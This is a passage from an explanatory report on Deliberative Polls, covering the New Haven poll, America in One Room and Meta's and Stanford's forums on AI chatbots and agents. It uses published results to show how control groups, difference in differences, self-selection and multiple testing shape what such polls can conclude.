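Here n is the number of people in the sample and m is the largest number of them whose rankings fit a single line. For revenue sharing, S rose from 0.47 to 0.78 among the people who discussed it first and from 0.56 to 0.63 among the others over the same period. For the airport, S started at about 0.8 in both halves and changed little. Discussion of revenue sharing, the less familiar issue, seems to have given people a common understanding of how the options relate, whether or not they agreed on the best one.

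### The formula and its assumption

The New Haven figures can also show how a difference in differences works. The formula, with B and A for the participants' averages before and after and B′ and A′ for the control group's, assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the event:

effect = (A − B) − (A′ − B′)

For revenue sharing after the first session, the participants are the people who had discussed it and the control group is everyone else:

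effect = (0.160 − (−0.153)) − (−0.086 − (−0.074)) = 0.313 − (−0.012) = 0.325

Discussion therefore moved opinion by about a third of a point on a scale two points long.

The formula assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the discussion. They can start from different places, so researchers can use the formula with control groups that they did not create by lottery. In New Haven the lottery also justifies a simpler method, comparing the two halves directly after the first session, which gives 0.160 − (−0.086) = 0.246. This estimate is smaller because the people who discussed revenue sharing first happened to start out less favourable to it. By either method, the discussion had a substantial effect.

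Without a lottery, the assumption that the groups would have moved in parallel can fail because they may react differently to the same news. It can also fail because of regression to the mean. If the participants start with more extreme answers than the control group, some of them will give answers closer to the middle the second time, simply because answers vary at random. Two surveys cannot prove the assumption, but they can show how alike the groups were at the start and how much the control group moved. If the control group hardly moved, a sceptic needs some reason why the participants would have changed without the event.

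### Who was in the control group for Dallas

America in One Room took place from 19 to 22 September 2019, shortly before the presidential primaries. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, report that 526 registered voters came and 523 completed the event. Participants discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in small groups and questioned panels of experts.

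NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited both the participants and 844 controls from its AmeriSpeak panel, a probability sample. NORC's *America in One Room* reports that the controls answered the same questions over roughly the same period but received no briefing materials and did not take part in the discussions. Meta's 2023 forum on AI chatbots also had a control group.

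Published descriptions leave some doubt about whether this was a randomised experiment. PolicyEd, an educational website, describes the control group as "randomly selected", which would make it resemble the electorate but not necessarily the people who attended in Dallas. According to Participedia, however, NORC drew one sample of registered voters and randomly assigned them to the two groups, and 1,101 controls completed the first questionnaire.

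Even if that is right, the lottery decided only whom NORC would try to bring to Dallas. Those people could refuse, and the published comparison includes only the ones who came. The controls only had to fill in questionnaires, although their number still fell by about a quarter, from 1,101 on the first questionnaire to 844. Comparing everyone assigned to each group, including those who refused to travel, would have preserved the benefit of random assignment.

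The two groups differed before the event. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, report that the controls were 11 percentage points more likely to have no education beyond high school, 8 points more likely to be white and 9 points more likely to own their home. Their policy views were also 0.33 points more conservative on a scale from 0 to 10. A lottery would very rarely produce so many differences in groups of this size. The groups were similar in other respects, and gave almost the same answers, for instance, when asked whether people who strongly disagreed with them had good reasons.

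The controls were therefore a quasi-control group in practice. They were still a better comparison than a group made up entirely of people who had refused to attend. Because they answered both questionnaires, researchers could subtract their changes from the participants' changes.

### Where the parties moved closer

Participants rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 as showing extreme partisan polarisation. A proposal met this definition if at least 15% of Democrats chose one end of the scale and at least 15% of Republicans chose the other. In each party, most of the other members who took a position also had to be on the same side of the scale as those who chose the extreme rating.

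By the end of the weekend, the average Democrat and the average Republican had moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals. The movement was statistically significant on 19, although that count includes one proposal on which the gap did not shrink significantly but both parties ended up in favour. That proposal was to rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement. Support for it rose from 23% to 62% among Republicans and from 66% to 88% among Democrats.

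Most of the change in opinion on immigration was among Republicans, while most of the change on expensive social programmes was among Democrats. The share of Republicans who wanted undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to live and work legally in the United States fell from 79% to 40%. Democratic support for a government-funded savings bond for every newborn child fell from 62% to 21%, and for a federal minimum wage of $15 an hour from 82% to 59%.

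The two parties sometimes moved closer by shifting in the same direction. Republicans' average support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 7.05 to 4.72, while average support among Democrats, who had opposed the idea from the start, fell from 3.30 to 2.39. The gap narrowed because Republicans' support fell more. On the Green New Deal, a plan for large public investment in infrastructure and renewable energy, the gap widened slightly.

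The control group's opinions hardly changed over the same period. When Fishkin and colleagues accounted for these small changes, the parties had moved significantly closer on 20 proposals, so the conclusion was much the same with or without the control group.

The controls matter more for a second finding, about partisans who began at the extremes. On all 26 proposals, Democrats and Republicans who had started at opposite ends of the scale moved towards each other, and they moved significantly closer than controls who had also started at 0 or 10. Republicans who had given a 0 to protecting people brought to the country illegally as children, for example, averaged 3.67 afterwards. Without the controls, this movement would be weak evidence, because a person who starts at 0 can only stay there or go up, so any random variation in the answers would look like moderation. The same effect applies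 to the controls, so it doesn't explain why the participants moved closer than they did.

Fishkin and colleagues also defend the cost of flying people to Dallas instead of mailing them a booklet. They cite the New Haven experiment, among others, as evidence that people who only receive information change their opinions little or not at all. This fairly describes the revenue-sharing result but fits the airport result less well, because the New Haven researchers concluded that most of the change in opinion on the airport occurred before the discussions began.

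### Feelings towards the other party

The researchers also asked people to rate the two parties on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (coldest) to 100 (warmest). These are the average ratings of the opposing party:

| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats in Dallas | 19.49 | 32.56 | 13.07 |
| Democrats in the control group | 21.75 | 21.06 | −0.69 |
| Republicans in Dallas | 20.16 | 34.63 | 14.47 |
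| Republicans in the control group | 19.47 | 19.05 | −0.42 |

The difference in differences is 13.07 − (−0.69) = 13.76 points for Democrats and 14.47 − (−0.42) = 14.89 points for Republicans. Both parties' ratings remained well on the cold side of the scale.

The groups were not identical, but their differences are unlikely to explain changes this large. Something other than the event would have had to warm participants to their opponents by about 14 points in a short period without warming similar voters in the control group, and no obvious piece of news would do that.

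A demand effect is harder to dismiss, because a control group cannot remove it. After a friendly weekend with people from both parties, some participants may have felt that they were expected to give warmer ratings. But the final questionnaire was confidential, which should have reduced the pressure.

Fishkin and colleagues also found that people with the most extreme policy views warmed most to the other party. Republicans who had given extreme answers on at least 16 of the 26 proposals raised their rating of Democrats from 5 to 29. This finding is much less secure than the averages in the table, because there were only ten such Republicans and the published breakdown has no matching figures for the controls. People who start near zero also have more room to rise.

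### Ten months later

NORC surveyed both groups again in July 2020, then shortly before the election that November, and once more after it. The July survey was the last to include the questions on the 26 polarised proposals. Fishkin and colleagues summarised policy opinions by averaging each person's answers to these questions into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The table gives the participants' average scores.

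| Issue | Before Dallas | End of weekend | July 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

Most of the change had disappeared by July. Opinions on the economy, which had moved to the right in Dallas, were nearly back where they started, and so were opinions on foreign policy, which had moved to the left. The overall score was still 0.09 lower than before the event, a statistically significant difference. But when the researchers compared this with the control group's change over the same ten months, there no longer appeared to be a lasting effect. If they had surveyed only the participants before and after, they would have attributed a small lasting shift to the event.

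The warmer feelings towards the other party faded in much the same way. In a question-and-answer document from the Stanford Woods Institute's *America in One Room Climate and Energy*, about a later poll in the series, the organisers acknowledge that participants return to their old opinions "to some degree".

Fishkin and colleagues argue that this does not undermine a Deliberative Poll as a form of consultation, because its purpose is to find out what people think when the arguments are fresh in their minds. Afterwards they forget some of what they heard, return to their usual friends and news sources, and live through new events. This is a good reply if the aim is to measure considered opinion, but it is less helpful to anyone who hopes a weekend of discussion will reveal settled convictions that people had never had the chance to form.

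### The difference in voting

In October 2020, more than a year after Dallas, 463 participants and 710 controls told NORC how they planned to vote. Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 points among participants (59.5% to 31.3%) and by 3.8 points among controls (44.6% to 40.8%).

This difference is startling, particularly as the changes in policy opinions had mostly faded. But it compares the two groups at a single point in time without subtracting any gap that already existed, so it is not a difference in differences. The groups had differed politically from the start. Among those who answered in October, the share of Democrats was about 3 percentage points higher for participants than for controls, and the share of Republicans was about 5 points lower. If everyone had voted for their own party, this imbalance alone would have produced 8 of the 24.4 points between the two leads.

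To allow for this, Fishkin and colleagues built a statistical model that predicted the controls' voting intentions from their pre-event characteristics, including party, education, policy views and opinions of both candidates. They then used it to predict how the participants would vote. The predictions were close for most participants. But those who scored between 3 and 5 on the policy scale, slightly left of centre, supported Biden more often than the model predicted, and the gap was widest among people without a college degree. The traits in the model therefore do not explain the whole difference, and some other trait that makes people willing to spend four days discussing politics could explain the rest.

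The researchers also considered whether Trump supporters had been more likely to drop out of the participant group than out of the control group. The average differences between the groups were there at the beginning and stayed about the same from one survey to the next, which makes uneven dropout unlikely. Another possibility was that the two groups had judged the government's handling of the COVID-19 pandemic differently, but people with similar policy views gave similar answers in both groups.

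Their own explanation is a "civic awakening", in which the weekend in Dallas made people more engaged as citizens and the engagement lasted after the opinions had faded. Participants followed the election campaign more closely than controls and were more likely to believe that their political opinions were worth listening to. By July 2020 they were also more likely to know which party controlled each house of Congress. They had shown no such gain at the end of the weekend, which suggests that they kept learning on their own.

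The evidence for these steps is weaker than the evidence for the overall difference between participants and controls. The researchers estimated how much of the event's effect on voting passed through each step. Closer attention to the campaign raised the probability of intending to vote by about 2.5 percentage points, and greater confidence in one's opinions and greater knowledge each added about 1 point. None of the three had a clear effect on support for Biden. Only the shift in policy opinions during the weekend did, raising the probability of voting for him by 1.8 points, or 4.9 among people in the middle of the scale. Support for Biden was 14.9 points higher among participants than among controls, so most of that gap remains unexplained.

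An opinion change that had faded by July could still influence a vote in the autumn, according to Fishkin and colleagues, because it was a sign of how deeply a person had engaged with the discussions. But their estimates assume that no unmeasured trait affects both a person's engagement and their vote, which is difficult to defend when the participants had chosen to come.

The effect on turnout is uncertain too. About 91% of participants and 86% of controls intended to vote for one of the two main candidates. Among people in the middle of the policy scale, where the researchers expected the largest effect, participants were 6.4 points more likely than controls to intend to vote, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers' estimates of the intermediate steps changed little when they checked public voting records, so exaggerated claims of having voted probably do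 not explain those results.

Even if the event did change how people voted, deliberation may not have been the only cause. Participants also met presidential candidates, according to *America in One Room* from Stanford's Center for Deliberative Democracy, and the event received wide national coverage. Being chosen for it could make a person more interested in the election, regardless of what they discussed there. A lottery among voters who had already agreed to travel would have removed the doubt about whether attendees already differed from the control group, and even the organiser of a small public event could run a similar one. Separating the effect of the discussions from that of the excitement would have required a further step, such as adding a second group who went to Dallas and met the candidates but did not deliberate.

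## Meta's forum on AI chatbots, 2023

On the last weekend of October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States met by video to discuss how AI chatbots should behave. Meta sponsored the event and called it a Community Forum. Fishkin's Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford University directed it as an early large-scale Deliberative Poll on AI. A control group of 1,108 people did not take part but answered the same questions before and after the event.

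The forum dealt with everyday matters, such as whether a chatbot may imitate a human or make use of past conversations, and none of its proposals concerned human extinction. It is useful here because the organisers published the average answers of both participants and controls to 36 questions in each country (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*). A reader can therefore draw conclusions from the participants' answers alone, as an organiser without a control group would, and then check which of them are still supported when the controls are included.

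### Two sessions with an automated moderator

Participants received a 50-page information pack and attended two online sessions of about three hours each. In each session, they talked in groups of roughly 8 to 12 and then questioned a panel of six experts, according to Democracy Technologies, an online publication that Meta invited to observe. The forum had 166 small groups.

Software moderated the group discussions. Participants clicked a button to join a queue and could speak for up to 45 seconds at a time. The platform prompted people who stayed silent, intervened when people were uncivil, and guided the group through the proposals and the arguments for and against each. Groups could vote to move on to the next proposal.

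The observer from Democracy Technologies saw that many participants did not realise they could give up the rest of their 45 seconds, so groups sat in silence where a human moderator would have stepped in. Some participants kept their cameras off and said nothing despite repeated prompts. Still, the software may affect the results less than these problems suggest. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes a Finnish trial that randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, by ordinary video call with a human moderator, or on this platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. Gelauff and his co-authors built the platform, but a different team ran the trial.

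Participants learned a modest amount. The share of American participants who knew what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate, or present false information as fact, rose from 34.0% to 49.6%. The share who could say what kind of data developers use to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, rose only from 19.5% to 24.4%.

### From 16,344 people to 1,545

The polling firm YouGov recruited everyone from its opt-in panels. It interviewed 16,344 panel members and asked whether they would be interested in a series of online discussions. About a third said yes. YouGov then divided these people into a group to invite and a control group. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the data, states that this assignment was random.

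| Stage | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewed | 4,003 | 4,272 | 3,987 | 4,082 | 16,344 |
| Interested | 1,533 | 1,296 | 1,290 | 1,357 | 5,476 |
| Invited to the forum | 1,061 | 1,005 | 940 | 968 | 3,974 |
| Took part | 336 | 402 | 414 | 393 | 1,545 |
| Assigned to the control group | 472 | 291 | 350 | 389 | 1,502 |
| Completed the second survey as controls | 362 | 236 | 272 | 238 | 1,108 |

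Self-selection occurred at three stages, as people chose to join a panel, to express interest, and then to turn up. Of the people interviewed, 9.5% took part, whereas 35% of those interviewed for the Manchester poll travelled to attend. Meeting online removes the burden of travel, which helps people with children or a disability, but Gelauff and colleagues note that the low commitment required can also make attendance volatile.

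The lottery accounts for the first two of these choices, because the controls had also joined the panel and expressed interest, but it does not account for the third. Of the people invited, 38.9% took part in the forum, which lasted a weekend. Of the people assigned to the control group, 73.8% completed their second survey, which took minutes.

If the assignment was random, the controls would have attended at about the same rate as the people who were invited, so roughly 580 of the original 1,502 would have come if asked. Even if all 580 completed the second survey, nearly half of the 1,108 controls in the final comparison would not have attended. Those people may have been busier, less curious about AI or less inclined to reconsider their opinions, and they cannot be identified from the data.

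As with the Dallas poll, comparing everyone invited with everyone in the control group would have avoided the problem, but the measured effect would have been smaller. If the forum moved attendees by 0.5 points on a ten-point scale and had no effect on people who stayed away, the average among everyone invited would move by only 0.5 × 0.389, or about 0.19 points, and the researchers would need a much larger sample to detect it. This comparison is impossible, however, because YouGov sent the second survey only to invitees who had attended.

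The participants and controls started with similar opinions in three of the countries. Their first answers differed significantly on three of the 36 questions in Brazil, two in Spain and one in the United States, about as many as chance would produce. In Germany they differed on 13. Chang and colleagues call the German differences small, but the largest was 1.1 points, more than any effect of the forum that they found there.

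### What weighting could repair

Chang and colleagues write that their results are weighted and "therefore" generalise to the population of each country. YouGov weighted the results by raking, which adjusts how much each respondent counts until the sample matches the population on one characteristic, does the same for the next, and repeats the cycle until all of them match. The characteristics were age, gender and education, plus race in the United States.

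Raking by age, gender and education does not correct for an excess of people interested in chatbots, unless that interest closely follows those traits. The forum's data allow a test for this excess, because participants reported in the first survey whether they had ever used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot. After weighting, 59.5% of the American participants had.

The true national figure was far lower. Pew Research Center's *Most Americans haven't used ChatGPT*, based on a probability sample, reported that 18% of American adults had used ChatGPT as of July 2023. The share had reached 23% by February 2024, according to a later Pew survey reported by HR Dive. Pew asked only about ChatGPT, so some of the gap could reflect people who had used only a rival product. But that cannot be the main explanation for a threefold difference, particularly as Pew still found only 34% in early 2025.

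The sample had a surplus of chatbot users, which affects the results. American users were 20 to 30 percentage points more favourable than non-users to a proposal to let people use chatbots however they like, including for romantic relationships, provided they are informed. Before the event, 37.1% of American participants supported it. If about 20% of the country had used a chatbot, and users and non-users nationally held the same views as those in the sample, national support would have been about 25% to 29%, or 8 to 12 points lower.

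YouGov could have corrected for this by adding chatbot use to the list of characteristics, but other unmeasured traits, such as willingness to spend a weekend talking about technology, would still have been unaccounted for. Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI*, an announcement from the centre that houses Fishkin's lab, describes the participants as "scientific samples". They were carefully chosen volunteers, so the claim that their opinions generalise to whole countries is too strong.

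Estimates of the forum's *effect* don't depend on representativeness in the same way. Chang and colleagues report that users and non-users generally changed their views in the same directions, which is some reason to think a sample with fewer users would have reacted similarly.

### One proposal in four countries

Participants rated most proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). One proposal was that developers should make chatbots as humanlike as possible even if the user is not informed. American participants opposed this from the start, and their average rating fell from 3.30 to 2.76. The fall was statistically significant at the 0.1% level, meaning that chance alone would produce a change at least that large less than 0.1% of the time, well below the usual 5% threshold.

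An organiser without a control group would conclude that deliberation had made Americans warier of chatbots that pass as human. But the controls also fell, from 3.70 to 3.58. Subtracting their change, as in the difference in differences explained earlier, gives:

−0.538 − (−0.12) ≈ −0.42

That is still about four-fifths of the original change, but it is no longer statistically significant. The same proposal produced a similar pattern elsewhere.

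| Country | Participants before | Participants after | Participants' change | Controls' change | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 3.94 | 3.32 | −0.61 | −0.09 | −0.52 |
| Germany | 2.76 | 2.07 | −0.69 | −0.50 | −0.19 |
| Spain | 3.20 | 2.78 | −0.42 | −0.19 | −0.23 |
| United States | 3.30 | 2.76 | −0.54 | −0.12 | −0.42 |

The participants' change was significant in all four countries, but the difference from the controls was significant only in Brazil. Germany shows most clearly why a control group is needed. German participants changed more on this question than participants in the other three countries, but Germans who had read no briefing and joined no discussion moved nearly three-quarters as far.

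The American result needs a different reading, because the controls there hardly moved. Significance disappeared mainly because the second comparison is noisier. The participants' change is uncertain only because of random variation among participants, whereas the difference adds the random variation among controls. If individual changes vary equally widely in both groups, with standard deviation σ, the standard errors are:

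participants' change: σ / √n

difference from controls: σ × √(1/n + 1/m)

Here n is the number of participants (393) and m is the number of controls (about 240). With these numbers, accounting for the controls would have made the margin of error 60% larger, even if the controls' average had not changed.

The difference of −0.42 was not statistically significant, but the effect could still be real. The 95% margin of error must be at least ±0.42, so the data are consistent with both no effect and an effect of −0.8 points. The difference was also negative in all four countries, which makes a small real effect more likely than the American result alone would suggest.

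### Sixteen changes, four differences

The same thing happens across the whole questionnaire. The table counts the significant results among the 36 questions in each country. (Three of the Spanish changes carry significance marks in the main tables but not in the appendix, and the count includes them.)

| Country | Participants changed significantly | Participants changed significantly differently from controls |
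|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 12 | 7 |
| Germany | 13 | 8 |
| Spain | 12 | 11 |
| United States | 16 | 4 |

When the control group is taken into account, deliberation changed the most opinions in Spain, where the count barely falls, and the fewest in the United States. Without the control group, the United States would appear to rank first.

Of the 16 American changes, 12 lost their significance when the controls' changes were subtracted, in most cases mainly because the margin of error widened. This does not mean that the 12 changes were illusory. The average size of 15 of the 16 changes was 0.43 points, and subtracting the controls reduced it only to 0.35. This average excludes a question about how often a chatbot should remind users what it is, which had its own set of answers. The controls moved about half as far as the participants or further on only three of the 12. They came closest to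 the participants on the idea that a chatbot built for a specific task should not answer questions outside it, where support rose by 0.35 among participants and by 0.22 among controls.

Comparison with the control group can also overturn a conclusion about the direction of an effect. *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (Broxmeyer, 2024), written by a governance director at Meta, lists as a key finding that a majority accepted humanlike chatbots after deliberating, as long as people are informed. In the United States, support for that proposal rose from 47.1% to 51.7%. But the average rating rose by 0.10 among American participants and by 0.40 among the controls. The difference was not significant, but there is no sign that deliberation produced the American majority. Part of the rise in percentage support probably came from undecided people picking a side,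 since the share answering "do not know" also fell.

Sometimes an estimated effect comes mainly from a change among the controls. German participants were slightly less favourable after the forum to people secretly using a chatbot's help in their relationships, moving from 3.16 to 3.04, but the controls fell much further, from 3.88 to 3.31. This produced a significant positive difference in differences of 0.45. Regression to the mean is a more likely explanation than the forum making Germans more tolerant of the practice, since the controls started 0.72 points higher. Germany's largest estimated effect, a difference of 1.01 on drawing information from national organisations, has the same weakness, because more than half of it comes from a fall among the controls.

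### Thirty significant results out of 144

Chang and colleagues compared participants with controls on 36 questions in each of four countries, for a total of 144 tests. At the 5% significance level, about seven of those tests (144 × 0.05 = 7.2) would give false positives on average even if the forum had had no effect. Because of this multiple testing problem, a single significant result picked from a long list is weak evidence.

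Thirty of the 144 were significant, so the forum almost certainly changed some opinions. The American results are less convincing on their own. Chance would produce about two significant differences among 36, and four or more about one time in ten if the tests were independent. They are not independent, because someone who values privacy will answer several of the questions the same way, and that makes several false positives at once more likely.

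The controls did not deliberate, but their answers still changed significantly in 13 of 144 cases, nearly twice the number expected by chance. News about AI or a testing effect could have caused some of this. Goyal and colleagues found that the controls' opinions tended to move closer together between the two surveys, and they attribute this kind of change to repeated questioning.

That finding casts doubt on another of the forum's headline results. Chang and colleagues report that the gaps between chatbot users and non-users generally narrowed, and Stanford CDDRL's announcement describes this as people beginning to bridge their differences. But the published comparison includes only participants. If opinions also converge among people who just answer the questionnaire twice, some of the narrowing would have happened without any discussion.

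The results most likely to be real concern a chatbot's use of past conversations to improve its answers. Four of the 144 differences were significant at the 0.1% level, where chance would be expected to produce fewer than one, and three of those four were on this subject. Compared with the controls, participants in every country became less favourable to the practice if users are not informed, by 1.15 points in Brazil, 0.60 in the United States, 0.49 in Spain and 0.46 in Germany. They became more favourable to it if users are informed and can see and delete their history, by between 0.33 and 0.99 points. Both differences were significant in every country except Germany. The four samples were independent, so chance is unlikely to explain why they all changed in the same direction.

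Average opinion can also stay the same while individuals' positions relative to one another change. Goyal and colleagues measured this with Kendall's rank correlation, which, setting ties aside, is the share of pairs of respondents who keep the same order in both surveys minus the share who swap. It equals 1 if every pair keeps its order, even if everyone's answers change. On 93% of the forum's opinion questions, the correlation was lower among participants than among controls, so deliberation seems to have reordered opinions more than repeating the questionnaire did. A lower correlation can reflect either reconsideration or careless answers from tired respondents, but the result is still a reason not to assume that deliberation had no effect whenever an average stays the same.

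### The rise in positive views of AI

The result that attracted most attention was that the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose in all four countries. It went from 77.6% to 81.7% in Brazil, from 56.4% to 61.0% in Germany, from 65.8% to 74.6% in Spain and from 49.8% to 54.4% in the United States. Broxmeyer listed this first among the key findings. *Navigating the Future of AI* quotes Alice Siu, the associate director of Fishkin's lab, as saying that the shift "underscores the value of informed discussion". MediaPost's *Stanford, Meta Find Chatbots Are Ready For People* inferred further that people accept the technology more readily the more they talk about it, and suggested that the advertising industry could benefit from teaching consumers about it.

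Chang and colleagues give no control-group figures for this question, since they compare participants with the controls only on the policy questions. The forum's most quoted result is therefore a before-and-after comparison of participants alone, the same evidence as a survey of an audience before and after a talk.

The missing comparison could matter a good deal. In Brazil, Germany and the United States the rise was significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level. These results would probably have lost significance in a comparison with the controls, which adds noise, even if the controls' views had not changed. The Spanish rise of 8.8 points was more secure. Because four separate samples agreed, the rise is unlikely to be just random variation, but a testing effect or a general warming towards AI that autumn could have raised the figure in every country.

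Even if the forum caused the rise, the reason may have been chatbot use rather than discussion. The share of American participants who had used a chatbot went up from 59.5% to 71.3% between the surveys, and people who try a new tool and find it useful may think better of it regardless of what they heard from the experts.

The headline was also broader than the questions behind it. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026), in a report on a later forum, explains that the figure combines three questions, about AI's impact on the respondent's everyday life, work environment and personal life. A person could say without contradiction that AI helps them at work and that it is a danger to society.

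### The sponsor and the agenda

Meta develops chatbots, so it had a commercial interest in the answers. It selected the four countries, all of which have many Meta users. Its generative AI and governance teams set the discussion topics with the Stanford researchers, according to Democracy Technologies. The Behavioural Insights Team, a research consultancy working with Meta, wrote educational materials for the participants. An advisory committee vetted the briefing materials and provided many of the experts. Chang and colleagues do not name its members, so outsiders cannot tell whether it included critics of the industry.

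A control group is no protection against a slanted briefing, because any slant counts towards the measured effect of the event.

The results do not look rigged in Meta's favour. Participants turned against chatbots that use old conversations or imitate humans without telling the user, and a company that collects data might have preferred the opposite. The organisers also published the full tables, including the comparisons that weaken their headline findings. Stanford CDDRL's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* describes Meta's later support for outside work on the data, though two of Goyal's co-authors helped build the platform.

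The sponsor's influence is easier to see in the choice of questions. Clegg (2023), writing as Meta's president of global affairs, announced the forum in *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI*. He argued that "hyperbolic optimism and pessimism" made it impossible for most people to know what to think about AI, and that openness from developers was the only solution. The forum asked how chatbots should behave, but not whether companies should release their models openly, as Clegg recommended, or whether governments should restrict what companies build. Participants could write their own questions for the experts but could rate only the proposals they were given.

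Many of those proposals came in pairs that differed only in whether the user is informed. People tend to prefer the version with disclosure when they rate such a pair, so this format partly explains the repeated finding that participants valued transparency. The changes over the weekend are harder to explain that way, because the control group rated the same pairs.

Canning Malkin, a researcher on citizens' assemblies, told Democracy Technologies that public bodies also set limits, before selecting participants, on what those participants can decide. But a company is less accountable than a government for what it does with the answers, and Meta did not commit in advance to acting on them. Some participants seemed unsure why Meta was consulting them. In an article excerpted by The Living Library, a writer who had seen Meta's process from the inside praised it as a proof of concept for democratic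 decisions across borders, but argued that it would be truly democratic only if participants had more power and the process were more transparent.

The agenda limits what the forum can show about public views on AI risk more than the statistics do. Participants considered bias, privacy, false information and loneliness, but they did not hear arguments for and against the claim that AI could escape human control. Their more positive view of AI after the weekend is therefore not a considered opinion about that danger.

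## Deliberative Polls on AI rules and AI agents, 2025

Fishkin's lab at Stanford ran three more Deliberative Polls on AI in the autumn of 2025. Like the 2023 forum on chatbots, they dealt with practical questions about how businesses and consumers should use the technology.

| Poll | Participants | Control group | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Deliberation on AI Policies (October) | 202 across the US, 52 in Colorado | 273 across the US, 67 in Colorado | Algorithms that make decisions about people |
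| Industry-Wide Forum (November) | 503 in the US and India | Not mentioned in the public summaries | AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks for a user |
| Community Forum on AI Wearables (November) | 300 in the US, 250 in India | Yes | AI glasses and similar devices |

### A poll about Colorado's law

The October poll took its proposals from the 2024 Colorado AI Act. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, the Act covered predictive algorithms that make decisions, not generative systems such as chatbots. Participants discussed AI in the workplace, health care and housing, as well as consumers' rights and the legal duties of the companies that develop such systems and the "deployers" that use them.

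The Act's main concern was discrimination. *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that deployers of high-risk systems had to assess the systems' impact and notify consumers before using them for an important decision. According to a Future of Privacy Forum policy brief, anyone who received an unfavourable decision had a right to receive a statement of reasons, make corrections and, if feasible, appeal to a human. These rules suit a weekend of deliberation because most people have applied for a job or a home, and can weigh the value of an appeal against the burden on employers and landlords without being experts on algorithms.

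The lab compared both sets of participants with controls and published the results in a final report. The size of the groups limits what any such comparison can show. On a question that divides people evenly, the 95% margin of error for the difference between the final answers of n participants and m controls is:

1.96 × √(0.25/n + 0.25/m)

This gives about ±9 percentage points for the national groups and ±18 for the Colorado groups. Researchers can narrow these margins by using people's first answers as well, but weighting usually widens them. The Colorado poll could therefore detect only very large effects on any one proposal.

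Negotiations over changes to the Act failed in 2025 (Rice, 2026, *SB 189*), and Colorado legislators postponed it to June 2026. By July the state had replaced it with a narrower law. The poll doesn't measure views on the new law, but it can still inform other states, most of which have introduced AI bills.

### The forum on AI agents

Six companies joined the Industry-Wide Forum: Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Participants met on the same Stanford platform that moderated the 2023 discussions. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* lists the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Collective Intelligence Project and academics from two Indian institutions among the outside reviewers who checked the briefing materials for balance and accuracy. Some of these reviewers also sat on the expert panels.

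Naming the reviewers improves on 2023, when the published results did not identify the advisory committee. However, one reviewer, the Collective Intelligence Project, was not fully independent. It had advised the forum from the start, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, and it announced its partnership with the forum in *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*.

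Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They were more open to the riskier uses if the agent protected their privacy or had to ask for approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about their cultural norms instead of guessing. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent.

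Neither summary gives percentages for these results or mentions a control group. As with the paired proposals of 2023, people could have preferred the version with safeguards from the start, so the greater openness to risky uses may not reflect a change of mind during the event. Stanford FSI's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that most participants in an earlier Meta forum on agents also valued transparency and consent. That agreement makes the preference more credible as a description of participants' views, but gives little evidence about what caused it.

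The lab still uses control groups. Its US report on the wearables forum, which it ran with Meta in the same month, has a chapter comparing participants with controls. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *AI Wearables* presents both national events as Deliberative Polls. The lab has announced a 2026 Industry-Wide Forum with more companies and a broader agenda.

### The missing subject

The premise of all three agendas is that companies will keep building more capable AI. Participants in the agents forum could say that an agent should ask before it spends their money, but neither summary includes a proposal to limit how capable agents become. The Colorado proposals did not cover generative AI.

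As of 6 December 2026, nobody appears to have held a Deliberative Poll on human extinction or loss of control over AI. The lab's list, *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments*, covers chatbots, agents and, in a Taiwanese poll, the use of AI to protect the integrity of information, but neither of these dangers. In February 2019, *Deliberative Polling* (qfrerichs, 2019), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposed Deliberative Polls on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. Its argument, like Fishkin's, started from rational ignorance.

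A few projects have come close. *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI*, written for Tech Policy Press by the project's researchers, describes the US Public Assembly on High Risk Artificial Intelligence, in which 40 randomly selected Americans spent eight days discussing AI's risks and benefits by video. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had 746 people help divide a budget among AI safety priorities. Each person tried three methods: joining a discussion with four AI agents that played other members of the public, sending an agent to speak for them, and giving their views to a single AI system. Participants changed their opinions more when they joined the discussion than when an agent represented them. But they never deliberated with one another, and they weren't asked whether to build a dangerous system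 at all.

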